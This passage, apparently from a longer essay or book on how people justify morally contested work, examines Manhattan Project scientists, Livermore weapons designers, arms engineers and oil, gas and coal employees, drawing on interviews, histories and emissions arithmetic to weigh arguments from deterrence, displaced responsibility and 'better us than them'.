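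If the work does serious harm, these same results may add to it. A tobacco company whose chemists feel confident and perform well may sell more cigarettes. Chemists who learn to discount their critics may also stop listening to the people who tell them about the harm. The tactics still protect self-esteem, as Ashforth and Kreiner said, but protecting it is not necessarily good.

In a related criticism, Bouwmeester and Kok argue that outsiders who object to someone's conduct on moral grounds usually want that person to behave differently and assume that they could. The more freedom someone has to act, the more outsiders blame them, so the head of a tobacco company may be blamed more than a factory worker. If such people merely normalize what they do, the public may see this as moral disengagement and despise them more. Bouwmeester and Kok cite the Dutch bank ING, which in March 2018 proposed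 a 50 per cent pay rise for its chief executive, withdrew it after a public outcry and lost many clients that month. The example is weaker evidence than they suggest, because the public was objecting to the pay rise itself, not to how bankers justified it.

Bouwmeester and Kok's own study looked at another response, reducing the harm. They interviewed 12 managers in Dutch consultancies, and one junior employee of each, about the pressure that managers put on juniors, which caused stress and burnout. The managers made excuses for this pressure, but they and their firms also tried to reduce the harm, for instance by giving juniors time off after intense periods and holding performance talks after every project. The researchers could not tell how well these measures worked and warned that firms could use them to get even more work out of people.

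An arms company can do less of this. Its critics object to the missiles themselves, so giving the engineers more time off would not satisfy them. An engineer there could still try to make the missiles more accurate, or persuade the company to refuse certain customers. Whether either would answer the critics depends on how many lives it saved and whether the company would have sold fewer missiles without her.

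A positive identity can also give people a reason to object. *Social Identity and Extreme Work* draws on interviews with 77 current and former activists at an American union for low-wage workers, 71 of whom saw the work as a moral duty. All eight who had left said they were dissatisfied with how well the union served the movement's goals. Eight people's accounts of why they left are weak evidence, and a union is very different from an arms company. Still, the missile engineer who is proud of sparing bystanders has a standard for judging her employer. If the company sells her guidance system to a government that aims at apartment blocks, she will have to find another justification or admit that the old one no longer applies.

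## Nuclear weapons scientists and arms engineers: national purpose and divided responsibility

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb lost their original reason for building it before they finished. The American-led Manhattan Project began largely because scientists who had fled Europe feared that Germany would get a bomb first. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that the Germans might be dropping atomic bombs on America in 1943. He had no access to intelligence about their work and assumed that they knew as much as the Americans did. The assumption was correct, but around the same time the Germans decided that a bomb would take too much effort and gave it a low priority.

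The Allies learned this gradually. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while any doubt remained. That February Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told members of Congress that America was probably in a race with the enemy, but by June he was speaking of the race in the past tense. In late November Samuel Goudsmit, who led the scientists searching captured German laboratories, judged that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. The Allies removed the remaining doubt in the spring of 1945, when they seized the last of the materials and scientists. In December 1944 a physicist could still honestly say that the danger was not zero, but nobody would have started such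 an enormous programme because of a danger that small.

### Why Rotblat left and his colleagues stayed

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico with the British team. In a passage that Miller (2005) reproduces on his blog, Rotblat recalled convincing himself that the Allies needed a bomb so they could threaten to retaliate if Germany used one. He never imagined they would use it first, even against Germany. He later recognized this reasoning as the argument people were making for nuclear deterrence.

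*Rotblat Account*, an extract from Rotblat's 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, describes how he came to have doubts. At a dinner in March 1944, Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then losing thousands of people a day fighting Germany. When it became clear late that year that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, Rotblat asked to leave. Security officers had compiled a dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He showed that much of it was invented, but the intelligence chief still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. He agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

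According to Marnham's *Shadow of the Bomb*, Rotblat was the only scientist who left Los Alamos on learning that there was no German bomb to fear, although Max Born and Lise Meitner had refused to work on the bomb. Rotblat asked why so many colleagues who had joined because of Germany did not leave too. The most common reason they gave him was scientific curiosity. They wanted to know whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Some believed that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat considered all of these colleagues part of the minority with a social conscience. He wrote that most of the scientists were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

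He was writing forty years later about people whose choice he had rejected, so he may have remembered their reasons as simpler than they were. His biographer, Andrew Brown, discusses other factors that may have contributed to his departure. But if his account is roughly right, few of his colleagues stayed because of a moral argument. Curiosity explains why a physicist would want to continue, but it doesn't justify continuing. Waiting for the test also left very little time for debate, since the test took place on 16 July 1945 and the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

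The argument about Japan is more serious. People are entitled to change their reasons when circumstances change, and American soldiers were dying in the Pacific. A fair test is whether a physicist who had never worked on the bomb would have joined in December 1944 to use it against Japan. If someone would have stayed for this reason but not joined for it, the work he had already done probably influenced him.

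Rotblat's departure did not stop the bomb. It raises the same problem as Bernard Williams's story of George, a chemist who must decide whether to refuse weapons work that someone keener will do if he turns it down. Rotblat moved into medical physics and spent much of his life campaigning against nuclear weapons. Even so, he wrote that he could not guarantee he would act differently in a similar situation.

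### Two attempts to influence the bomb's use

Some of the scientists who stayed tried to influence what the government did with the bomb. *The Franck Report* (1945), by James Franck, Donald Hughes and colleagues at the Chicago laboratory, said that scientists had once been able to disclaim responsibility for how people used their discoveries, but that atomic power was too dangerous for that. It proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. If America attacked Japan without warning, the report argued, other countries would not trust it when it later asked them to give up such weapons. The report added that even if international control was hopeless, America should put off revealing the bomb and use the time to extend its lead, because revealing it would immediately start an arms race.

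Four senior physicists advising the government rejected the idea five days later. Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945), in *Science Panel’s Report to the Interim Committee*, wrote that no technical demonstration was likely to end the war and that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They added that they had no special competence in the political, social and military problems that atomic power had created, though they had just given advice on one. The government had asked for their opinion, and some modesty was appropriate. But the disclaimer also made it easier to recommend dropping the bomb without feeling responsible for the result.

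The physicist Leo Szilard, who had helped start the project, tried to reach President Truman directly. In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) and 69 co-signers asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had made the surrender terms public in detail and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. Szilard's first draft had gone further and opposed any use. In a cover letter of July 4, 1945, sent to other laboratories with an earlier version of the petition, he pointed out that people condemned ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, and that the scientists would have less excuse for keeping quiet.

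*Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2016) describes what happened next. People at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, signed the petition until the military stopped it from circulating. Edward Teller planned to collect signatures at Los Alamos, but the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, told him that scientists had no business meddling in politics. Teller later said he was ashamed of having listened. Szilard gave the petition to Compton, who passed it up the chain of command to Groves. Groves held on to it until August, Stimson's assistant then filed it as secret, and Truman never saw it.

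Few of the signers worked on weapons after the war. Many could not get security clearance, and others no longer wanted to do weapons work. Government files contain lists that sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important", often with the dates their jobs ended.

The project's secrecy also limited who could object. Groves told people only what they needed for their own tasks, so many of them didn't know they were making a bomb. Bandura's diffusion of responsibility usually describes how people think about their share in a harm, but the project divided the work so thoroughly that some workers couldn't think about theirs.

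The scientists who did know and left the decision to the president relied on him to hear the arguments, but Groves controlled what reached him. The petition's failure does not rule out insiders influencing how a government uses their work, because Szilard and his colleagues made their demands when the bomb was nearly finished. They would probably have had more leverage while the project still depended on them.

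### How designers at Livermore came to see deterrence as ethical

Weiner (2023) explains how deterrence made nuclear weapons seem necessary after the war. Governments could admit how destructive the weapons were and still want them, because the purpose was to ensure nobody used them. This gave weapons designers a moral justification that would not end when one enemy was defeated.

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson studied the people who held this view at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. According to MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture*, he had been an anti-nuclear activist, but became curious after debating a Livermore scientist who believed passionately that his work was honourable. Gusterson moved to the town in 1987 and published *Nuclear Rites* in 1996. In a talk transcribed by The Singju Post, he explained that he had no security clearance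 and could not go past the laboratory's cafeteria. Instead, he interviewed people, joined the laboratory's singles' group and its basketball and baseball teams, and went to a different church each week. He therefore learned a good deal about how designers explained their work, but could not watch them do it.

He had expected to find conservative Cold Warriors. In a 2008 interview with the anti-nuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott, he said many were Democrats, some had protested against the Vietnam War, and about three-quarters of those he interviewed were active Christians. One weapons designer told him that working on conventional weapons would be immoral, but that he was comfortable designing nuclear weapons because he was sure nobody would ever use them.

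Not everyone arrived with this conviction. In a passage from *Nuclear Rites* quoted by the Los Alamos Study Group, a former laboratory administrator says most employees came because they needed jobs and the pay was good, and never gave much thought to the morality of the work. McMaster University summarizes Gusterson's account of "Sylvia", a Japanese-American warhead designer whose aunt had survived Hiroshima with radiation sickness. Sylvia said she joined because the work was interesting and she was afraid of big weapons and wanted to see for herself what was going on. She told Gusterson she was protecting children and wanted the weapons to be as predictable as possible.

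Gusterson argued that the laboratory gradually changed how newcomers saw themselves, including what they feared and what excited them. If this is moral disengagement, it is a gradual process. DeWitt describes the resulting attitudes in *At Peace With the Bomb*. A theoretical physicist at Livermore since 1957 and one of its internal critics, he reported that colleagues would say they worked on nuclear weapons "so that they will never be used". Most staff thought this was enough to justify their careers. But he also wrote that people who did not share the managers' hawkish views were not promoted to high positions, so the agreement at the top was partly a result of selection.

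### What testing and secrecy did for the group

Gusterson told Caldicott that designers lived for nuclear tests. They competed to have their ideas chosen, and those who succeeded might work 70 or 80 hours a week as the test approached. In the late 1980s there were about eighteen tests a year, some costing as much as $50 million. The team buried what they always called a "device" in the Nevada desert and watched needles flicker on instruments in a control room. Within hours the ground usually collapsed into a crater, and some designers liked to go back and look at it. The designer Carol Alonso told Mother Jones (1995) that after her tests she and her family would take a long holiday, hiking in the Himalayas or sailing around Tahiti.

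Gusterson saw the tests as rites of passage that brought the scientists together and gave them confidence in deterrence. *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997), a review of his book in MIT Technology Review, quotes his description of a test as a "symbolic simulation" of deterrence. After enough successful tests, the scientists felt that people could control nuclear weapons in general. But a successful test is evidence about physics and engineering, and it can't show how a frightened head of government would behave in a crisis.

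Secrecy made the scientists feel like members of a select community and kept them apart from people who might disagree. According to MIT Technology Review, they learned to avoid anything that might look suspicious, such as going to a peace group's meetings. They could not discuss their work at home, and one wife learned what her husband was working on only when she sat in on his interview with Gusterson. Secrecy also made it harder to leave, because a designer might not be able to show other employers what he had done.

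Most of the scientists mentioned the effects of their bombs on people only in passing. They said a nuclear explosion "carbonized" its victims and avoided saying it burned them to death. Gusterson compared three scientists who had seen bombs explode above ground. One called the explosion spectacular. Another found it stunning but had a heavy feeling that led to lasting misgivings. The third was so terrified that he wet himself, and he eventually gave up weapons work. Three cases prove little, but they fit Gusterson's view that designers need to keep some distance from what a bomb does to a human body. Keeping that distance became easier after the two countries moved their tests underground.

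It also became harder for any one person to feel that a weapon was their own work. Gusterson (2005) argued in *A Pedagogy of Diminishing Returns* that individual contributions became more anonymous as the laboratories grew and matured.

### Whether the designers were in denial

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton called the belief that nobody would ever use nuclear weapons a form of denial. In *The Genocidal Mentality*, he and the sociologist Eric Markusen went further, arguing that weapons designers had much in common with Nazi doctors who experimented on prisoners. A Kirkus reviewer thought the analogy was overblown. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, also reviewed the book. According to the summary of his review (Bethe, 1990), politics was probably the strongest motive for developing the bombs, and psychological analysis cannot solve the political problem of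 avoiding nuclear war.

Lifton's explanation, denial, implies that designers are pushing away a fear they would otherwise feel. Gusterson emphasized instead that the laboratory produces feelings, including pride and confidence. He applied the same analysis to anti-nuclear activists, who learned to imagine the explosion and feel vulnerable, often with the help of doctors who described the injuries in detail. On this view, neither the designer's calm nor the activist's terror is simply the natural reaction to a nuclear weapon. Gusterson did not reject the idea of denial completely, though. He told Caldicott that designers described bombs with many metaphors of birth and almost none of death, which one could see as denial.

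Gusterson's approach makes it easier to understand the designers but harder to say whether they were right. MIT Technology Review's critic, who had also written a book about people who make nuclear weapons, complained that Gusterson treated the two sides as "competing regimes of truth" and avoided judging between them. The complaint is fair, because a fear of nuclear war can be both learned and justified, as a child's fear of traffic is.

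Designers objected to this kind of analysis. *Ethics and Nuclear Weapons Research* (Brown, 1989), a paper by a Livermore scientist, quotes the political scientist Joseph Nye, who criticized opponents of deterrence for inventing theories about people's motives instead of answering their arguments.

### Credit for peace and responsibility for war

In his paper, Brown gives the two justifications that weapons scientists use most often. He wrote that the goal of his work was to avoid war, and that every year without a major war between the superpowers was further evidence that deterrence worked. He also pointed out that Congress defined the laboratories' task each year, and that most voters wanted a strong defence. He admitted that this appeal to voters was "more of a populist than an ethical justification".

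These justifications fit together badly. A designer who says her warhead keeps the peace is claiming some credit for a large effect on the world. If she then says that only elected leaders are responsible for its use, she is taking credit for the good effects while refusing responsibility for the bad ones. This is particularly hard to defend in the case of deterrence because, as Nye argued, a weapon that nobody could possibly use would deter nobody. The peace she takes credit for depends on a real chance that someone will fire the weapon. Brown did not completely deny being responsible. He wrote that he and his colleagues had acquired a responsibility for weapons that could affect the survival of civilization.

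Brown quotes a better version of the appeal to elected leaders from Bryan Hehir, a Catholic priest who helped draft the American bishops' letter on war and peace. Hehir expected laboratories to push new technology because that was what they were for. He thought politicians should listen to them and then decide, but not on technical grounds alone. This is a sensible division of labour in a democracy, provided the politicians hear the truth.

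Scientists who shape what leaders believe share some responsibility for what those leaders decide. Livermore's analysts told a presidential commission that every proposed way of basing the MX missile was flawed, while the laboratory was designing the missile's warhead. But DeWitt accused the laboratories of selling new weapons in Washington and fighting limits on testing. Roy Woodruff, who ran Livermore's weapons design programme, objected when Edward Teller and another colleague gave policy makers overly optimistic assessments of an X-ray laser for missile defence. His managers preferred that he not send the same officials a correction, and he resigned his post.

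### Whether deterrence works

The case that deterrence prevents nuclear war is strong. A government that expects to lose its own cities if it launches a nuclear attack has little to gain from one, whatever its ideology. This holds as long as enough of the other side's weapons would survive the attack and the attacker believes its enemy would fire them. The record since 1945 fits this reasoning. Great powers fought two world wars in the first half of the twentieth century, but the United States and the Soviet Union were hostile for four decades without fighting each other directly on a large scale, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. Franck and his colleagues predicted that other countries would need three or four years to catch up, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. They also feared that a country with fewer bombs would be tempted to launch a surprise attack,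 but no country has launched one.

The main objection is that this record is too short to support much confidence. According to a chapter published by Realist Revolt, people are very sure that deterrence is safe but have almost no real evidence for it. If deterrence has the same 1 in 1,000 chance of failing every year, the chance of no failure in the 81 years since 1945 was 92 per cent. If the yearly chance is 1 in 100, it was 44 per cent. The long peace therefore favours the 1 in 1,000 figure by only about two to one. Over the next hundred years, the chance of at least one failure would be about 10 per cent at the lower rate and 63 per cent at the higher one. Brown was right that each peaceful year is evidence for deterrence, but it is very weak evidence.

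A Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory study examined four ways of assessing how likely deterrence is to fail: historical cases, expert judgement, probabilistic risk assessment and the theory of complex systems. None of them can draw on past nuclear wars between two nuclear-armed states, because there have been none. Deterrence has probably made deliberate attacks less likely, but nobody knows whether it has been safer overall than the international control that Franck and his colleagues wanted, which governments never put in place.

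A weapons designer also needs more than the general claim that deterrence works. Robert McNamara, a former Secretary of Defense, thought that a few hundred nuclear weapons, and surely no more than about five hundred, would be enough to deter an attack. If he was right, a Livermore scientist in the 1980s needed a further reason to design yet another warhead. Brown replied that the strategic balance kept changing and that weapons had to change with it to remain safe and able to survive an attack. But he also said that one advance, missiles with several warheads that can each hit a different target, had made the balance less stable. These missiles reward striking first, because one of them can destroy several of the enemy's while they are still on the ground.

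Ray Kidder, a veteran Livermore designer, challenged the laboratory's case for continued testing. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, he told Congress that experienced designers could keep existing weapons reliable without test explosions by remaking them as they aged. The United States stopped testing in 1992, and the laboratories turned to simulations. A scientist could accept Brown's whole argument about deterrence and still agree with Kidder that existing weapons could be maintained without testing.

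### Weapons that armies expect to use

An engineer at a conventional missile company can rarely say that nobody will use her product. This is why Gusterson's designer thought such work was worse than his own, even though one of his bombs could destroy a city. She can still argue that her missiles deter attack, but if armies are already firing them, she also has to defend what they do when they explode. The Swedish arms employees, none of whom designed weapons, made the deterrence argument when they spoke of protecting borders, and shifted responsibility to the government when they cited its export rules.

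The obvious way for an arms engineer to defend the explosions themselves is to say that the weapons are accurate. The editors who introduced Caldicott's interview noted that some people praised drones as a moral alternative to traditional warfare, and that American officials counted all military-age men near a strike as combatants. An engineer who relied on official casualty figures would therefore have overestimated how many bystanders her guidance system had spared.

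Companies may also be worse than laboratories at telling the government what it doesn't want to hear. The physicist Charles Townes, who led the commission on the MX missile, wrote that most of the industrial organizations were cautious about reaching conclusions contrary to Pentagon policy, while Livermore's staff stated their disagreements plainly. Townes was not a neutral judge, since he was a professor at the University of California, which managed Livermore, and was writing to the university's president. But a company that depends on Pentagon orders does have a reason to keep its doubts to itself. If it does so, its engineers cannot assume that officials had all the facts when they made their decision.

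Engineers who write AI software for armies can shift responsibility to the person who checks its output. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Google replied that the software flagged images for people to review and was for non-offensive uses. This public defence does not show what the project's engineers believed. The argument also depends on how carefully people review the images. An analyst who has little time and sees mainly what the software has flagged may be making less of the decision than the engineer supposes.

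## Oil, gas and coal employees facing climate change

Many oil engineers took their jobs before large numbers of people objected to producing oil at all, whereas weapons designers knew when they applied that their product was meant to destroy things. *Enacting aspirational modes of being*, an interview study of 30 oil and gas employees, includes two with 38 years in the industry, who must have started in the mid-1980s. By the time such objections were common, engineers who had joined that early already had mortgages, specialized skills and colleagues they liked.

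Oil, gas and coal employees could deny that their products were changing the climate, or accept that they were and find a reason to carry on. An engineer who accepts the science has to justify the work, while one who honestly disbelieves it does not.

### From disputing the cause to accepting it

The best-known survey comes from Alberta, the Canadian province with the oil sands. *Risk Management Approach Could Motivate Climate Change Action* (Lefsrud and Meyer, 2013) summarizes the answers of about 1,000 professional engineers and geologists. Their 2012 academic paper sorted the answers into five frames, or ways of seeing climate change.

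| Frame | Share | Typical view |
|---|---|---|
| Comply with Kyoto | 36% | Humans are the main cause, and governments should cut emissions |
| Nature is overwhelming | 24% | The climate changes in natural cycles that humans barely affect |
| Fatalists | 17% | Humans and nature both play a part, but there is little point in acting |
| Economic responsibility | 10% | The cause is uncertain, and regulation would damage the economy |
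| Regulation activists | 5% | Humans and nature both play a part, and regulation is needed |

The remaining 8 per cent fitted none of these. Hardly anyone denied that the climate was changing, but respondents disagreed about the cause and the remedy. They belonged to a professional association and did not all work in oil, so the table doesn't show what share of oil employees rejected the science. It does show that technically educated people in an oil province disagreed about it. Lefsrud and Meyer suggested that campaigners stop arguing over belief and talk about risk, because even a sceptical manager has reason to prepare for drastic regulation.

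Norwegian evidence is similar. A study summarized by NAAEE, an environmental education association, looked at science graduates training as teachers, many of whom had lost petroleum jobs after the 2014 slump. They accepted that the climate is changing more readily than that humans are the cause. The former petroleum workers no longer had an industry salary to protect, so if the industry had shaped their views, its influence continued after they lost their jobs.

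More recent interviews had different results. Halttunen, Slade and Staffell (2022), in *We don't want to be the bad guys*, interviewed 12 people who worked, or had worked, on climate matters at large international oil companies. All 12 called human-caused climate change a significant threat and acknowledged that the industry's current operations conflict with limiting it. But one said they had not thought the threat "imminent", and a few ranked it below other problems because they did not find it very serious.

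*Enacting aspirational modes of being* sorts employees by how they relate to their company's claims about climate, and none of its five stances is denial:

- championing the company's position as one's own;
- shifting responsibility to others, and so supporting the company by default;
- trusting the company;
- weighing its claims critically while still going along with them;
- rejecting the claims and keeping a distance.

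Helen, who had worked in the industry for 26 years, was one of those who trusted their company. She said she would not have stayed so long without feeling that it was "always trying to do the right thing, you know, whether or not they are". Her last few words suggest that having this feeling mattered more to her than whether it was accurate.

So in the recent evidence, accepting climate change while justifying the work seems more common than denying it, at least among office staff at the big Western companies. Neither study used a random sample. Halttunen and colleagues deliberately chose people with climate expertise, and the larger study's lead author, a former oil employee, recruited partly through personal contacts and LinkedIn. Drilling crews in Alberta or Texas might answer quite differently.

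### Workers who used to be admired

Norway's oil workers had more esteem to lose than most. According to a critical account by the Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung, a German left-wing foundation, parliament adopted ten principles in 1971 that called for national control of the oil and moderate extraction for the public good. Oil workers then fought hard for safety, decent conditions and a say in decisions. A worker who took part could fairly feel he had helped build the country.

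Science Norway describes a University of Oslo report, based on conversations with union representatives and environmentalists, in which oil workers feel cornered. They think they are losing the support of other unions, the young, the media, politicians and people who live far from the oil towns, and they feel pressure from their employers. They especially distrust environmentalists. Eirik Birkeland, an oil worker who leads a union on the Ekofisk field, complains in Havarktis' *I think it’s easier to start a debate about oil shame* that the debate "paints everything in black and white".

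The dirty-work theory predicts distrust of critics, but this distrust was much weaker among the climate specialists. Though some accused campaigners or the public of hypocrisy, all 12 also praised the critics for speaking up. One disagreed with some of what Greta Thunberg says but admired how she had mobilized children and their parents. Critics may be easier to admire for someone whose job is to reduce emissions than for someone who works on a platform the critics want to close.

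Houeland and Jordhus-Lier (2020) held six focus groups with Norwegian petroleum shop stewards, the employees who represent union members at work. The stewards described themselves as active in the green transition as workers, but did not see it as part of their union role. The article's title quotes the phrase "not my task". This reasoning displaces responsibility onto others, and it has some merit, since members elect stewards to defend their jobs and pay. But Norwegian oil unions have considerable influence over energy policy, and stewards who use it to keep fields open are already involved in climate policy.

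Coal miners have a similar history of public esteem, and much of the research on them examines how that esteem survives. In a 2010 study, the sociologists Shannon Elizabeth Bell and Richard York analysed Friends of Coal, a campaign by the West Virginia coal industry. Mining jobs had been disappearing for decades, largely because machines replaced miners, but the campaign still presented coal as the centre of the state's economy and culture. It put its name on a college football game, for example. The study shows an employer supplying an ideology, but it does not show how miners think about climate change, because it did not examine their own reasoning. A miner who hears that coal *is* West Virginia may take criticism of coal as an insult to his family and never consider the argument about carbon dioxide.

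### Customers, governments and the poor

The oil employees who accept climate science often say that other people are responsible for acting on it. One of the climate specialists asked, "how willing is Joe Bloggs down the street to give up petrol cars". Simon, who had worked at one of the five largest companies for 11 years, pointed to politicians. He said that with enough "political will", his chief executive would have had more power to continue on a greener path.

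Consumers do cause emissions when they drive, and a company that stopped selling petrol tomorrow would leave many of them stranded. But the claim that demand is the cause is false to the extent that companies have helped to keep demand high. Halttunen and colleagues cite research showing that large oil companies lobbied against emission rules and confused the public about the science. An employee can't consistently say that regulation is the government's job if her company pays people to prevent it. Nick Smith, whose family has supplied coal and oil for four generations, says that companies that point to rising demand "sidestep their own role in shaping markets" (Wallis 2026, *As the Oil Majors Retreat on Climate Promises, Industry Insiders Are Asking*, an opinion article).

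Even where demand really is independent of the oil company, the customer's responsibility doesn't cancel the producer's, because both are needed for the petrol to burn. An ordinary driver also has far less control over whether their town has buses than an oil company has over what it invests in.

Employees speak with more feeling when they make the moral argument that their work helps people in poverty. Tony, an engineer with 38 years in the industry, had worked in places where people lived in abject poverty. "You lift those countries up by providing energy," he said. One of the climate specialists found it hard to focus on making every hurricane "slightly less strong" at the expense of people who would otherwise have no power. The anthropologist Mette High found that oil and gas people in Colorado connected their work with religious devotion and compassion. In *Projects of devotion*, High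 argues that this expresses their own moral ambitions, though it may look like an echo of company publicity.

Energy does lift people out of poverty, and rich countries that grew wealthy on coal and oil are in a weak position to lecture others. But for this to justify a particular oil project, the oil has to reach people who lack energy, or the revenue has to benefit them. There must also be no cheaper way to supply them, and the project must do them more good than the warming does them harm. Several interviewees themselves objected that many countries that need energy to develop will also suffer most from climate change. Tony's argument is strongest for a gas plant in a country with frequent power cuts, and gives little support to an oil field whose output goes to motorists in Germany.

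Halttunen and colleagues noticed that people who argued this way tended to treat "energy" and "fossil energy" as the same thing. One said, "No one has the right to tell someone they can't have energy." The dispute is about where the energy should come from, and hardly anyone wants to tell people they can't have it.

### Cleaner and more ethical oil

An employee can also accept that oil does harm and argue that her company does less harm than whoever would replace it. One interviewee assumed that somebody will develop any profitable oil and gas. "Do you want that activity to be as responsible as possible," this person asked, and concluded that it was better left to international companies, which face pressure from investors, than to state-owned ones. Others said that producers in Russia and the Middle East were likely to be less responsible and to emit more. Bandura would call this advantageous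 comparison, but unlike many such comparisons, it includes the factual claim that the worse producer would take the careful one's place.

The "better us than them" case for safety-focused AI companies rests on the same claim as the one for oil companies, that a more careful producer displaces a worse one. Oil is useful for examining this argument because most of the quantities in it are measurable.

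Norwegians make an environmental version of the "better us than them" argument. Norway has taxed carbon dioxide from its offshore industry since 1991 and powers some platforms with electricity from shore, so producing a barrel there causes less pollution than in most countries. The Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung mocks the resulting belief that Norwegian oil "defies the laws of physics" and is part of the solution to global warming. The criticism has merit because most of the emissions come from burning the oil, and cleaner production doesn't reduce those.

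Suppose a careful producer withdraws one unit of oil and rivals replace a share *s* of it, the substitution rate. Let *b* be the emissions from burning a unit, *p* the careful producer's emissions from producing it, and *q* the rivals'. The withdrawal avoids *p* + *b* and causes *s*(*q* + *b*). Staying in business is therefore better for the climate only if

*s* > (*p* + *b*) / (*q* + *b*).

Burning crude oil releases about 73 grams of carbon dioxide per megajoule. Mohammad Masnadi and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2018 that extracting the oil and getting it to a refinery adds about 10 grams on average worldwide. If a careful producer adds only 5 grams and its rivals add 10, its production lowers total emissions only if rivals would replace more than 78/83, or 94 per cent, of the oil it withdrew. If the rivals are very dirty and add 20 grams, this share, *s*, must still be above 84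 per cent. Most economists' estimates of *s* are lower than that.

One interviewee unintentionally explained why rivals will not replace every barrel. This person said that restricting supply just raises prices and brings more oil from Russia and the Middle East. But higher prices will also lead some people to drive less or buy a more efficient car. The Norwegian engineer is right that her oil is cleaner to produce, but producing it is good for the climate only if rivals would otherwise replace nearly all of it.

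Ezra Levant, a Canadian political commentator, defended the oil sands in his 2010 book *Ethical Oil* by comparing Canada with exporters such as Saudi Arabia and Iran on the treatment of women, minorities, workers and critics of the government. Canada's environment minister soon adopted the phrase "ethical oil". Canada does far better on most of these points, and an Alberta engineer may reasonably prefer to work where she can vote and join a union.

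On emissions, however, Saudi oil does better than Canadian oil. Much of the oil in Canada's oil sands is so thick that companies have to mine it or heat it with steam. Masnadi and colleagues estimate emissions of about 18 grams per megajoule for Canada and about 5 for Saudi Arabia. With those figures, *s* would have to be about 117 per cent for a Canadian withdrawal to leave emissions unchanged, so emissions would fall even if Saudi Arabia replaced every barrel. An Alberta engineer who compares her oil with Saudi oil therefore can't claim that hers is cleaner and has to defend it on human rights alone.

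That defence depends on whether Canadian production takes money away from repressive governments. It may take away a little, because extra supply lowers the world price. But Saudi oil is among the cheapest to produce, so Canadian oil may mostly displace more expensive oil from elsewhere, perhaps from another democracy. Canada's good record on women's rights does not help Saudi women unless Canadian production weakens the Saudi state.

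The argument is stronger when there are few suppliers and buyers can't easily switch. One interviewee asked whether the world wanted to rely on "Russian gas and Saudi Arabian oil", no more than a few months before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Russia then cut most of its pipeline gas to Europe, and Norway became Europe's largest supplier. That winter, a Norwegian gas worker could truthfully say that her work helped Europeans heat their homes without giving in to Moscow. This justifies supplying the gas on security grounds, but it doesn't settle how long Europe should keep burning it.

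The oil case also shows a limit of any "better us than them" argument. Care in production can reduce only the harm that comes from production. When most of the harm comes from the product itself, a careful producer does nearly as much damage as a careless one, and can justify its presence only if almost all of its output replaces what others would have sold. For AI companies, much of the argument's strength depends on how far careful developers can make the product itself safer, which an oil company cannot do with petrol.

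### Changing the company from inside

Antoine, a 25-year-old at a French oil and gas company, told Welcome to the Jungle in *The moral burden of working for and with polluting industries* that he could drive the change to a sustainable future from inside the industry. On his way to work, he had recognized people he had marched with a year earlier among the protesters outside the offices. He had kept his old standards and defended his job as another way of pursuing them.

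Sustainability managers have tried this for longer, in many industries. The management scholars Christopher Wright and Daniel Nyberg interviewed some of them in Australia. Their 2012 paper with a colleague describes how these managers move between identities. With executives they are rational managers who talk about costs, with other staff they are green change agents, and sometimes they are committed activists. One manager quoted by The Conversation asked, "how do you have passion without being seen as too passionate?" Another, quoted in Wright and Nyberg's *Emotions, corporate environmentalism, and climate change* (2015), hoped in 2010 that "we will trade our way out of this somehow".

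Oil, gas and coal employees who want climate action present it as good business so that they will be heard. One climate specialist in the oil industry said it really helped to describe renewables as an opportunity rather than a problem. This tactic is sensible, but an argument for wind farms based on profit stops working when oil becomes more profitable than wind.

*Enacting aspirational modes of being* describes several people with similar experiences. Gary had reservations about joining a "dirty type of industry", but his company's plans for new energy reassured him. Within weeks the oil price was high, the company was leaning back towards fossil fuels, and he thought his only option was to look elsewhere. Rachel, who cared deeply about the climate, had already left once after about ten years, when colleagues told her to keep her head down. She returned to work on a relaunched green strategy,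 partly because the company felt like family. When it cut the strategy back, she burst into tears at the office and went home. She blamed the need to satisfy investors, saying "it's gonna hobble the pace of the transition", whereas the interviewee quoted earlier had expected investor pressure to make Western companies more responsible.

After similar changes in her company's strategy, Julie listened to the critics, reconsidered, and decided that the company had found the right balance. She often caught herself defending it because criticism felt personal. It is hard to tell from the outside whether she judged the new strategy on its merits or adjusted her view to fit it.

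Employees who say they are helping from inside are right if they get the company to do something it would not otherwise have done, and the company keeps doing it when it costs money. Good intentions or a job title with "transition" in it are not enough to show this. Wallis reports that BP and Shell have slowed their emissions targets or expanded fossil fuel investment after earlier pledges. This is evidence that insiders have less influence than they hoped, but they may still have some, since the companies might have retreated further without them.

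Some employees try to make up for their work in private, which is not one of Bandura's mechanisms. Jay gave up owning a car and became mostly vegetarian at home. Angela felt so guilty about an extra bonus during a cost-of-living crisis that she gave large sums to her children's teachers. Peter joked that a 20 per cent salary premium was "approximately what it costs to get people to sell their soul". People who had stopped censuring themselves entirely would not talk like this. Liz went further and began looking for acquaintances outside the industry who would challenge her every few months, which is the opposite of a social buffer.

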